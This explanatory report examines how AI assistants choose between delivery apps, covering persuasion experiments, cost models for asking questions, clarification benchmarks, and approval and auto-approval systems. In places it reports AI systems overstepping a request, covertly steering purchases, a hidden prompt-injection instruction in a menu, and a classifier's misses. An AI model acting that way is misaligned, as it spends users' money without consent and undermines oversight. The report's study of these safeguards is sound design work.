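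The accuracy column shows what share of the books a participant named as promoted really were promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, and most noticed none. Even in the group that saw the undisguised persuasion, only 22.3 percent reported any bias.

What the chatbot said influenced these human readers' choices, but an option's position, which strongly affects models, hardly did. The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose, although Salvi and colleagues had predicted that they would. These results cast doubt on the idea that an assistant returns control to the user by listing the options. If it lists DoorDash and Uber Eats side by side and then praises one, the list may not protect the user much.

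Assistants might have less influence over which delivery app people use than over which book they choose. Readers picking a free book from a large catalogue probably have weak preferences, whereas a person with an Uber One membership has a firm reason to resist a suggestion to use another app. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) comes closest to testing a choice between two apps. People chatted with a GPT-4 shopping assistant and then chose between two books. Changing only the instructions about which book to promote shifted demand toward that book.

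Readers who were steered didn't seem to end up with books they valued less. Salvi and colleagues let everyone exchange their book for $1, and between 30 and 39 percent kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were as good on average as the rest, whereas a company that pays to be recommended may have a worse or more expensive product to sell. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion, or roughly one in seven of the people who had kept it. The books were the same as before, so these people apparently minded how they had come to choose them.

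*The price of advice* (Zac and Gal, 2025; also described in ProMarket) reports a laboratory experiment in which 265 people each got €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and could keep whatever they didn't spend. One group used ordinary online search, and the others got help from ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had told to push more expensive products. All three chatbot groups spent more than the search group. The increase was largest with the altered ChatGPT, at just over €1 on average. Judging by Amazon's user ratings, the extra money did not appear to buy better clothes.

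Only the altered ChatGPT was designed to steer shoppers. People who used the ordinary ChatGPT or Gemini also spent more, which Zac and Gal attribute partly to the chatbots' tendency to recommend established brands, whereas Amazon's own search favours best sellers. A preference for famous brands can cost shoppers money even if nobody intended it. Measuring the effect of steering alone would require comparing the altered ChatGPT with the ordinary one, and the ProMarket article gives no figure for that difference. User ratings are also a crude measure of a T-shirt's quality. The experiment is better evidence that chatbot advice can raise spending than that companies are using it to do so.

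In 2026 DoorDash added a chatbot, Ask DoorDash, to its app. According to Quartz, the company said that carts built through the chatbot in early testing were worth over 35 percent more than a standard grocery order, and that customers completed them five times faster. DoorDash earns more from larger orders, but the 35 percent figure doesn't show that the chatbot steered customers into spending more. Customers chose whether to use it, and someone who photographs a week's shopping list would probably spend more than someone who is out of milk, even in the ordinary app. The chatbot may also make it less tedious to add things that people want. And if the company compared carts with completed orders, some of the difference may be items that customers never bought.

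To detect steering, DoorDash would have to assign customers at random to two versions of the chatbot, one with instructions that favour the company's revenue and one without, and compare what they bought. Randomly assigning customers to the chatbot or the ordinary app wouldn't be enough, because the form of a conversation can affect spending by itself. *Splurging with Alexa*, by Park, Han and Sela, for example, examines how shopping by voice changes the way people weigh costs against benefits.

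### Switching to another assistant

Switching assistants is only a partial remedy for an Android user who distrusts her assistant's picks, because Google restricts screen automation to preloaded assistants. That is due to change in the European Union, where the European Commission adopted binding measures on 16 July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large digital platforms. According to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), users will be able to start their preferred assistant by voice and have it act in their apps from July 2027.

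The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 Android features that Google must open to rival assistants, with the user's consent. They include screen automation, and one of the Commission's examples is an assistant that opens a food delivery app and orders a dish "as usual". Google must open most of these features by 1 August 2027. By August 2028 a phone must also be able to listen for several assistants' wake words at once, so users can call on different assistants for different tasks. Google's head of Android, Sameer Samat, objected that users can already change the default assistant, the Slovenian newspaper Slovenske novice reports. Users can do this, but the Commission complains that the replacement can't do what Gemini does.

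None of the 11 features concerns how an assistant chooses between two apps that can do the same job. A user who leaves Gemini because it keeps opening DoorDash may find that the new assistant keeps opening Uber Eats and gives just as little explanation.

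## Deciding whether to ask

An assistant could ask our pizza buyer, "DoorDash or Uber Eats?" She could answer in a couple of seconds if she had her phone in her hand. If she had put it down to set the table, the question might delay dinner. Whether it is worth asking depends on how likely the assistant is to guess right and how bad a wrong guess would be.

### Horvitz's thresholds

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied the standard analysis of this kind of decision to office software. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the program can take the next step. The paper's example was LookOut, an experimental program that worked alongside Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to check her calendar or schedule an appointment. It then did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or opened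 the calendar and filled in what it could.

LookOut chose by expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. If *p* is the probability that the user wants an appointment, then

expected utility of acting = *p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted)

where *u* is the value of an outcome to the user on a scale from 0 to 1. The same formula, with different values of *u*, covers asking and doing nothing. An unwanted question usually bothers people less than an unwanted calendar window, but someone who does want the appointment would rather have it straight away. Doing nothing is therefore best when *p* is low, asking when it is in the middle, and acting when it is high.

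The cut-offs between these depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted window is more disruptive, so LookOut should require a higher probability before it acts. If she is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so it should act at a lower probability.

The pizza buyer has already asked for help, so doing nothing would be a poor choice at any probability. The assistant only has to decide how to choose an app, which is easier to work out with losses than with utilities.

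### Three ways to place the order

Let *p* now be the probability that the assistant guesses the right app, *L* the user's loss if it guesses wrong, and *c* the cost of asking her, including her time and the interruption. The expected costs are:

- acting silently: (1 − *p*)*L*
- asking first: *c*
- acting with a notice and an undo button: *n* + (1 − *p*)[*d*·*r* + (1 − *d*)*L*]

Asking is better than acting silently when (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability that the guess is right, *L* is the user's loss if it is wrong, and *c* is the burden of being asked. The assistant can also act and show a notice such as "Using DoorDash. Tap to switch.", which takes effort *n* to read. If the guess is wrong, the user catches the error with probability *d* and loses *r* in reversing it. If she misses it, she loses *L*.

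The values in this version of the pizza order are invented. A wrong guess costs the user $6, of which $5 is a delivery fee that her Uber One membership would have covered and $1 is for the annoyance. A question costs her $0.50 and a notice $0.10. She catches four errors in five, and switching costs her $1. The part of the formula in square brackets is 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $6 = $2, so acting with a notice costs $0.10 + $2(1 − *p*).

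| Chance the guess is right | Act silently | Ask first | Act with notice and undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $3.00 | $0.50 | $1.10 |
| 0.70 | $1.80 | $0.50 | $0.70 |
| 0.90 | $0.60 | $0.50 | $0.30 |
| 0.99 | $0.06 | $0.50 | $0.12 |

The assistant should ask when *p* is below 0.80, act and show a notice with undo when *p* is between 0.80 and 0.975, and act silently above 0.975. If it could only ask or act silently, it should ask whenever *p* is below about 0.92. The undo button therefore saves the user some questions and lets her reverse some choices that the assistant would otherwise make silently.

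If 70% of local users prefer DoorDash and the assistant knows nothing else about this user, *p* is 0.70 and it should ask. If she has also used DoorDash for her last twenty orders, *p* might be 0.95, and a notice would be enough.

The notice works well here only because the user usually sees it and can switch easily. Suppose instead that she sees it half the time, and the assistant has already filled a cart by then, so switching costs $3. A notice is then the best option only when *p* is between about 0.91 and 0.93. If an assistant relies on undo, it should announce the app before it starts filling the cart.

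The assistant can use the same calculation to decide which other missing details to ask about. If a medium pizza is right nine times in ten and the wrong size costs $3, guessing medium costs $0.30 on average, which is less than the cost of asking. If a mistake about a nut allergy would be as bad for the user as losing $1,000, even a 1 percent chance of one is equivalent to losing $10 on average, so the assistant should ask.

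### When the answer lasts

These figures treat each order separately. If the assistant stores the user's answer and she places ten orders before the answer goes out of date, a single $0.50 question costs $0.05 per order. Asking is then cheaper than acting silently whenever *p* is below about 0.99. It is also cheaper than giving a notice every time, because ten notices cost $1 even if the assistant never makes a mistake.

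An assistant that guesses wrong without asking is likely to repeat the mistake. At $6 an order, ten orders through the wrong app would cost the user $60, so asking early is worthwhile. The question may need to be a little longer, since the assistant has to find out whether her answer applies only tonight or to every order. The saving lasts only as long as her answer stays true. If she cancels Uber One after the third order, the assistant will keep using Uber Eats for a reason that no longer applies.

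### Where the numbers come from

An assistant has to estimate *p*, and it may be overconfident. A *well calibrated* assistant is right about 80 percent of the time when it is 80 percent sure. If an assistant is 95 percent sure of the user's preferred app but right only 75 percent of the time, it will use a notice because it expects this to cost $0.20. The true cost is $0.60, which is more than the cost of a question. How often a model picks DoorDash is also a poor estimate of *p*, since a low temperature exaggerates slight preferences.

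*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has language models estimate such probabilities to decide whether to ask. For each possible question, the model predicts the likely answers and how good its best action would be after each one. The question's value is the average improvement over acting now. The model asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds the burden of asking, and otherwise acts. With two apps and a user who knows which she wants, the question's value is (1 − *p*)*L*, so the rule for the pizza order is a special case.

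The researchers tested this method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. For the shopping task, they removed details such as size and colour from the requests. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The models' probabilities were reasonably calibrated when they guessed animals but less so when they diagnosed patients. In one comparison, when the penalty for asking was highest, the method did worse than never asking. The researchers set this penalty themselves, so the results don't show how much questions bother people.

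The user is the best judge of *L*, because she knows how much she cares about her money, her data and the restaurant's share of the bill. An assistant's maker may weigh these differently, because it loses a transaction if a question makes her give up on the order, while she pays any unnecessary delivery fee. LookOut let users set the utilities or simply choose the two thresholds. Few people would want to enter utilities to order a pizza, but many could say, "Ask me if it would cost more than $5 extra."

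The formula for asking also holds only if the user knows the answer. She may want whichever app is cheaper tonight but not know which one is. If her answer is right with probability *q*, asking costs *c* + (1 − *q*)*L*. When *q* is 0.9, asking costs $1.10 instead of $0.50 and is better than acting silently only if *p* is below about 0.82. The assistant would do better to check both prices first and include them in the question.

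Some questions don't help even when the user is well informed. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), models tend to fall back on safe, generic questions that yield little information. "Any preferences?" takes as long to answer as "DoorDash or Uber Eats?", but the user may reply only "extra cheese", which doesn't settle which app to use.

How disruptive a question is also depends on when it comes. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites older research showing that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do a task, and that they need time to recover from a badly timed one. Horvitz found that people spent longer reading long emails before they wanted scheduling help, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those emails. If the user didn't reply to a question, LookOut apologised and disappeared. A food assistant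 that disappeared would leave the user without dinner, so after a minute or two without a reply it might fill a cart and notify the user.

### When the user can correct the assistant

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest published test of notice with undo. Its method, REVOIR, compares the value of asking first with the value of acting and then hearing the user's correction. One test used ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. The conversation ended with the assistant's answer in one version, and the user could correct the answer in the other.

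With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer clarifications (questions plus corrections) when corrections were possible. This fits the formula, in which some questions become unnecessary when a mistake is easy to reverse. However, the simulated user corrected any unwanted answer, so *d* was close to 1, whereas it is close to 0 for a real user who doesn't notice that her order went to DoorDash.

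In another test, assistants planned cooking tasks for simulated users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied about half of these preferences, roughly as many as a system that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions. When it also had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. A few well-chosen questions can evidently be as useful as a long list, though the researchers haven't yet tested this with real users.

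### How well agents ask

Most assistants don't calculate the value of a question, and experiments suggest that by default they ask too few questions. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 500 chat requests that lacked a crucial piece of information. Another model scored the replies and deducted points if a question didn't address the most important gap. The average score was 24.2 percent, and 12 of the older models scored under 10 percent. Four of the newest, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62.2 and 81.4 percent.

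Adding to a request can make a model less likely to ask a question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9 percent on one test, but almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit, lowered its score. Every request in the test needed a question, so the scores don't measure how often a model asks unnecessarily.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of mistake in programming. They had a model shorten 500 descriptions of software faults, leaving out important details. An agent got either the full or the short version and could ask questions of a simulated user who knew the full one. A neutral prompt told the agent it could ask if anything was unclear, while a stronger one said that asking was critical to success.

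| Model | Neutral prompt: needless / missed questions | Strong prompt: needless / missed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% / 44% | 3% / 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% / 81% | 36% / 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% / 97% | 6% / 66% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% / 31% | 4% / 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% / 57% | 93% / 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |

The first figure in each pair is the share of full descriptions that led to a question, and the second is the share of short ones that didn't. With the strong prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished full descriptions from short ones fairly well. Llama asked about nearly everything, and Qwen never asked.

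Which model would serve a user best depends on the cost of each kind of mistake as well as on these percentages. Suppose half of all requests are unclear, a question costs $0.50 and every missed question leads to a $6 loss. With the strong prompt, Llama would cost the user about $0.65 per request and Claude Sonnet 4 about $0.75. If a missed question costs only $3 on average, perhaps because the agent often guesses right, Claude is cheaper, at $0.48 against Llama's $0.56. Asking about everything makes sense when missed questions are expensive enough.

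The agents' questions differed in quality, which that comparison doesn't account for. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agents to ask, Llama averaged 2.6 rather general questions per task and learned the least. Qwen averaged about six questions and Claude Sonnet 4 about four, but they learned similar amounts. The Claude Sonnet models looked through the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek often asked for technical details that a user wouldn't know. In the pizza example, looking first would mean checking the user's past orders and both apps' prices before asking her anything.

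Agents given only a short description performed up to 74 percent better when they could ask questions. They still solved fewer tasks than when they had the full description from the start. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89 percent as many, and Llama solved 54 percent as many.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in combination with four harnesses. The 20,160 runs covered 48 computer tasks, each with a full version and six others in which the goal, the context or a constraint was unclear or missing. For a food order, the goal is what to buy, the context might be which saved address to use, and a constraint might be "nothing from Uber Eats". A run counted as a success only if the agent finished the task and respected every constraint.

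| What the instructions lacked | Success | Estimated success if questions got full answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | – |
| Goal unclear | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context unclear | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint unclear | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents asked for clarification in 8.5 to 10.7 percent of the underspecified runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6 percent in the fourth, NullClaw. The harness affected this rate more than the model did, whereas in UnderSpecBench the model mattered more. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of an answer by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the full version. This estimate is probably optimistic, since the agents in Ambig-SWE did worse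 with answers than with full instructions.

The results for missing constraints are the most worrying for our pizza buyer. The agents finished 77.5 percent of those tasks, about as many as with full instructions, and broke a constraint in every one they finished. A user may well have an unstated rule, such as avoiding Uber Eats because of what it charges restaurants, though it is harsh to judge an agent by a rule that nobody told it. "Order me a pizza" doesn't sound incomplete, so it wouldn't prompt the assistant to ask about her reasons for avoiding an app.

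The low rates of asking seem to conflict with HumanAgencyBench, where the newest models usually did ask. One possible reason is that an agent with tools can always take some action, whereas a chatbot with too little information can only guess or ask. More reasoning may not make models ask more often. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4-mini above its low setting, it asked very few questions. They suspect that the model used the extra effort to work on its answer rather than to decide whether to ask.

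### Claude Code's question tool

A product can make questions easier to ask and answer. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) explains how the Claude Code team did this. Claude could already ask questions in ordinary text, but the team found that answering them took too long.

The team first attached questions to the tool that Claude used to present a finished plan. This confused Claude, because it had to supply a plan and questions about it at the same time, and the user's answers might contradict the plan. Next, the team told Claude to write its questions in a set format that software could turn into buttons. Claude usually did this but sometimes added sentences, left out options or dropped the format.

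The third design, AskUserQuestion, is a separate tool that Claude can call at any point. It shows a box with several options, and Claude can't continue until the user answers. The team settled on this design because Claude called the tool readily and the tool's output worked well. Anthropic gives no figures on how often Claude uses it or whether it prevents mistakes.

A box with two buttons, "DoorDash, $31" and "Uber Eats, $26", would lower *c* because the user could answer it faster than a written question. It would also stop the assistant from filling a cart before she has chosen, but if she has walked away, the order waits until she returns. Even with such a tool, the assistant has to judge when a question is worthwhile. In UnderSpecBench, one model asked more often in a harness with a question tool but overstepped just as much.

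### How often to ask

The argument for asking often is that a needless question takes the user a few seconds, while failing to ask a needed one can cost her money every week. She may also want to make the choice herself, which the formulas leave out. Suppose she minds a silent choice by an amount *v* even when the assistant guesses right. Her expected loss from a silent choice is then (1 − *p*)*L* + *v*, and if *v* is greater than *c*, she would rather answer a question however good the assistant's guesses are. If she is glad to have less to decide, *v* is negative. In Cheng and colleagues' study, some of the people who watched an "agent" shop minded silent choices, and others were glad to have less to decide.

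However, the cost of asking adds up over several questions. The pizza order doesn't specify the app, restaurant, size, toppings, address or tip. Asking about all six at $0.50 each would cost $3, half the loss from choosing the wrong app, and the sixth question probably annoys the user more than the first. Dong and colleagues warn that asking too often can frustrate users and lose their trust, and that the questions may lead users to reveal sensitive information. Sturgeon and colleagues point out that experienced users may know their request is vague and still prefer a quick best guess.

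These objections apply to asking about everything, but much less to asking one question about the app if the user's answer will hold for months. Horvitz also suggested that an uncertain program can do less but do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user pick the day. An assistant that doesn't know which app she prefers could likewise find the pizza in both and show her the two totals, without filling a cart in either.

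## What confirmation steps protect, and what they miss

Besides asking questions, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude all use a *confirmation step*, a pause in which the user must approve a proposed action before it takes effect. Suppose the assistant asks our pizza buyer, "Place this $31 order on DoorDash?" If she says no, her answer won't show whether she disliked the app, the restaurant or the price. Asking "DoorDash or Uber Eats?" would let her choose the app, and the assistant could act on either answer.

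According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code users can set its multiple-choice questions to close after one, five or ten minutes without an answer, and Claude then proceeds on its own judgment. But a request for permission stays open until the user responds. A food assistant could guess which app to use if the user doesn't reply, but it shouldn't treat silence as approval to pay.

### The forms of approval

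*Plan approval* comes before the work starts. The assistant might propose to open DoorDash, find a large margherita for under $35 and fill a cart, and the user can accept or change all of this at once. Objecting is easiest at this stage because there is no cart yet. But a plan may be as vague as "find a pizza and prepare the order", and it can't include the total because the assistant doesn't know it yet.

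*Action approval* covers a single step, such as sending a message to the driver. The user knows what she is agreeing to, but a long task can produce dozens of approval requests.

In a *handover*, the assistant stops and the user does the step herself, for example by tapping "Place order" in the DoorDash app. As long as the assistant stops, this protects her better than a yes-or-no prompt, because no payment happens unless she taps the button.

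*Advance permission* is a single approval, such as "always allow", that covers many later actions. It spares the user repeated prompts, but she has to give it before she knows what those actions will be.

### Gemini's approvals on Android

Gemini's screen automation uses all four. Google says that if Gemini shows the user an action plan, she can change it by typing what she wants done differently. "Use Uber Eats instead" should therefore work if the plan names DoorDash, but Google doesn't specify what a plan has to contain.

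Google says that during the task, Gemini may hand over to the user when it needs a password or payment details, or when the next step is to sign in, create an account or complete a transaction. It also "aims to" ask for confirmation before it sends a message or changes a detail such as the delivery address. However, Google warns that Gemini could mistakenly buy something without the user's permission. An unauthorized purchase could also result from *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or app for the assistant to follow. A restaurant's menu might contain a hidden instruction to place the order immediately.

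Google tells users that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, "including mistakes and unexpected results like purchases", and calls monitoring the most important protection. That is a lot to ask, since much of the feature's appeal is that it works in the background while users do something else. Users who look away rely mainly on Gemini stopping before the payment.

In June 2026, Google's help page listed three settings for advance permission: "Always allow", "Ask every time" and "Do not allow". They applied to screen automation as a whole. Le Goff reports in *Pixel 10 : Gemini prépare les courses à l’écran* that by late November, Google required permission for each app. If the three settings also exist for individual apps, a user who picks "Ask every time" would learn, before Gemini fills a cart, that it is about to use DoorDash.

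Le Goff also found that Pixel 10 owners can now stop a task but can't take control of it on the screen. According to the June page, users of all supported phones could do this. If Gemini opens the wrong delivery app on a Pixel 10, the user has to stop the task and start again.

Google's browser-based Gemini Agent relies more on confirmation prompts. *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* describes a list of proposed tasks, each with "Confirm" and "Decline" buttons, and a "Confirm all" button for the whole list. Gemini Agent should also ask before it makes a purchase or submits a web form. Google advises against scheduling sensitive tasks, because they might run while the user is offline and unable to stop them.

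### Purchases in ChatGPT and Claude

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists purchases among the connected-app actions that may need extra review. ChatGPT may show an approval card describing the app and the proposed action, with buttons to deny the action, allow it once or, in some cases, always allow it. For the pizza, the card would name DoorDash and presumably give the price. ChatGPT may also refuse the action without asking the user.

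A user who has selected "Allow all actions" for an app may not get a confirmation card. OpenAI makes an exception for financial transactions such as asset trades. Even with a saved permission, the user must confirm each of these separately, in a process the financial company controls. It is unclear whether this rule covers buying a pizza, because OpenAI's wording refers to financial providers, and a delivery company is not one.

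ChatGPT agent, which works in a web browser, asks the user before taking "actions of consequence", according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*. AARP, an American organisation for older people, quotes OpenAI as giving a purchase as an example. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the agent also hands the browser to the user for logins and has a "watch mode" for certain sites, where the user must supervise it.

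Buzz Manchester, reviewing OpenAI's ChatGPT Work, complains that the company doesn't explain how it decides which actions are consequential. OpenAI partly explains this on its app permissions page, where it says an action may need more review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. Filling a DoorDash cart affects another service, but it exposes little and is easy to undo. By these criteria, ChatGPT Work probably wouldn't ask the user to confirm the choice of app.

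Anthropic says Claude confirms the details with the user before it books, buys or reserves anything through a connected app. Separately, it promises that Claude will show both apps when two fit the request. Someone who has connected two delivery services should therefore be asked which one to use and later asked to confirm the purchase, so they control both the choice of app and the spending.

In the browser extension Claude in Chrome, Claude is not allowed to make purchases or create accounts in any mode, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. It could presumably still fill a cart for the user to buy. In manual mode, the extension's older side panel shows her a plan that lists the websites Claude intends to use, and it has to ask again before using any others. If Claude planned to use DoorDash, she would see its website on the list before anything was in a cart, and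 could ask for Uber Eats instead. This comes closer to protecting the choice of app than any purchase check does.

The newer side panel, which runs Anthropic's work assistant Cowork, doesn't give the user a plan to approve. Claude may ask a question or two before it starts. By default, a safety check approves most actions in the user's place. In manual mode, Claude asks the user to approve every action.

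### What the user can catch at the checkout

Approval at checkout protects the user from mistakes she can spot in the cart, the address or the total. Le Goff recounts that when Singh asked Gemini to reorder a coffee, it reproduced the entire earlier order. Anyone who reads the cart before paying can see the extra items. A working confirmation would also have given Fowler a chance to refuse the $31 eggs.

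Here is how several mistakes would look to our pizza buyer:

| What went wrong | What she sees at the checkout | How she can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The pizza costs $90 | The total | Decline to pay |
| The assistant added a drink | The drink in the cart | Remove it |
| The order is going to her old flat | The address | Change it |
| The assistant started a trial membership | Perhaps only a missing delivery fee | Find the membership and cancel it |
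| The pizza costs $31 on DoorDash and $26 on Uber Eats | "DoorDash" and $31 | Build a second cart in Uber Eats and compare |

She has little reason to build that second cart, because $31 is an ordinary price for a delivered pizza and the comparison may save her nothing. Paying is reasonable given what she knows, so her approval is weak evidence that she agrees with the choice of DoorDash.

A stricter confirmation step wouldn't help. If the assistant made her wait ten seconds or use her fingerprint, she might check the total more carefully, but the total would still be $31.

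To protect the choice of app as well as the payment, a confirmation would have to show:

- the other apps that could fill the order, including any the assistant couldn't check;
- the total in each app for the same or a similar pizza, after fees and membership discounts;
- the reason for proposing DoorDash, including any payment or partnership that influenced it;
- a way to switch to Uber Eats that takes about as much effort as accepting DoorDash.

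The confirmation would also have to appear before the assistant fills a cart, when the assistant can still recommend an app and ask the user to choose. For example, it might write, "This pizza is $31 on DoorDash and $26 on Uber Eats. You used DoorDash last time, so I'd order there," above a button for each app.

Gemini can already do part of this. *Gemini's floating overlay now helps you compare prices, check warranty terms* (Mehta and AssembleDebug, 2026) describes an Android feature that takes a screenshot of a shopping page and can compare the product's price across apps. But the user has to ask for the comparison, and for a delivered pizza the assistant might have to fill a cart in both apps, which takes longer and leaves an unwanted item in one cart.

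If the assistant can't get both totals, it can still add "Uber Eats not checked" to the confirmation. The user would then know there was another option, though not which app is cheaper. In Mumbai, a note that Gemini can't operate Swiggy would explain why the user was looking at a Zomato order.

### Approving out of habit

A better confirmation is useful only if people read it. Some of the best recent evidence comes from Claude Code, which used to ask permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts and described the result as *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gave a figure of 97 percent.

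Attentive users could also have a high approval rate, because most of the commands are probably safe and routine. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. A plan contains more to disagree with than a command to run a test, which may explain much of the difference. Still, people evidently do object when an approval involves a real decision. This is a reason to show a pizza buyer a short plan that names the app instead of asking her to approve each tap.

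According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users had also reduced the number of prompts they saw, either by using a mode that skips permission prompts or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

Anthropic then tested how well people catch a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of these commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

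The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer working on her own project. They knew they were in a study, though not what it measured, and may have assumed that nothing they approved could do damage. The overall rate may therefore be too pessimistic. The testers refused less often as the prompts added up, as one would expect if they were getting tired. But people who approve everything quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so those who reached it may have been less careful from the start.

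These rates shouldn't be applied to food orders. Anthropic says developers can face dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Someone who orders dinner once a week sees only one checkout, and her own money is at stake, so she will probably at least read the total. Her attention is more likely to fade if the assistant also asks her to approve opening the app, searching for pizza and selecting a size.

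People outside coding do complain about repeated prompts. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a ChatGPT user who keeps project plans in the app Notion describes approving the same kind of update every time and asks for an option to allow it permanently. This is only one complaint, and the updates may well be harmless, but someone who expects to approve every prompt has little reason to read the next one carefully.

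### Letting a classifier approve

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by having a *classifier* make most of these decisions. The classifier is a model that sorts an assistant's proposed actions into those to allow and those to block. Anthropic calls this auto mode. From 14 August 2026, it was the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user had already set a different default.

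Some actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the user's project, skip the classifier. Anthropic describes a two-stage check for the rest. The first stage quickly gives a yes-or-no verdict and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons about it in the second stage before deciding. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the manual prompts return.

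Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it would have allowed. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

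An earlier test used actions from Anthropic employees. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A similar error in a food order would be treating "get me the best deal" as permission to start a paid membership.

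Anthropic produced or commissioned all of these figures, and it has an interest in showing that auto mode works. The experiment also favoured the classifier because it used clearly dangerous commands, which the classifier is built to catch. Anthropic says auto mode doesn't replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

The approach has spread beyond coding. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* says the browser extension now uses the same mechanism. In an update on 22 October, the company said auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. OpenAI's comparable option, Auto-review, can approve requests for extra access in the user's place. OpenAI's *Permission modes* warns that Auto-review can make mistakes.

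There is a good case for fewer prompts. Someone who clicks through fifty prompts gets little protection from them, while the classifier caught dangerous commands at the same rate however long the session had lasted. Frequent approvals also undermine the reason for using an assistant. When OpenAI launched Operator, which was supposed to ask before submitting an order, Futurism complained that this "throws a wrench into the premise" of an agent acting for its user. If software handles the routine approvals, people may pay more attention to the few that remain, although none of Anthropic's figures measure this. A spending limit set in advance could also block the $90 pizza without a prompt.

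But the classifier checks whether an action is safe and authorised, not whether the user would prefer a different one. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes a check that compares consequential actions with the original request and blocks any that don't match. Orders on DoorDash and Uber Eats both match "order me a pizza", so the check would approve either.

One of Claude Code's rules nearly covers this problem. If a user says "cancel my job" and Claude picks the computing job with the most similar name, Claude Code's classifier blocks the cancellation because the user may have meant another job. Claude would be making the same kind of inference if it picked DoorDash for a user who hadn't named an app. But cancelling the wrong job could destroy another person's work. There is little reason for a safety check to stop Claude from filling a DoorDash cart,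 since an unpaid cart harms nobody.

A stricter rule wouldn't fully solve the problem either. Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not what apps and websites return, which keeps instructions hidden there from influencing its decision. If a delivery assistant used the same design, its classifier could block an order because the user hadn't named an app, but it couldn't detect that the pizza was $5 cheaper on Uber Eats.

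Automatic approval can also remove information that the prompts gave users. In manual mode, Claude in Chrome's newer panel asks for permission to act on a website. If Claude chose DoorDash, the first prompt would presumably name that site while the user could still easily switch to Uber Eats. In auto mode, the user may not learn which app Claude chose until the cart is full. Asking about the app separately would prevent this without bringing back a prompt for every step.

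## Learning and storing what the user prefers

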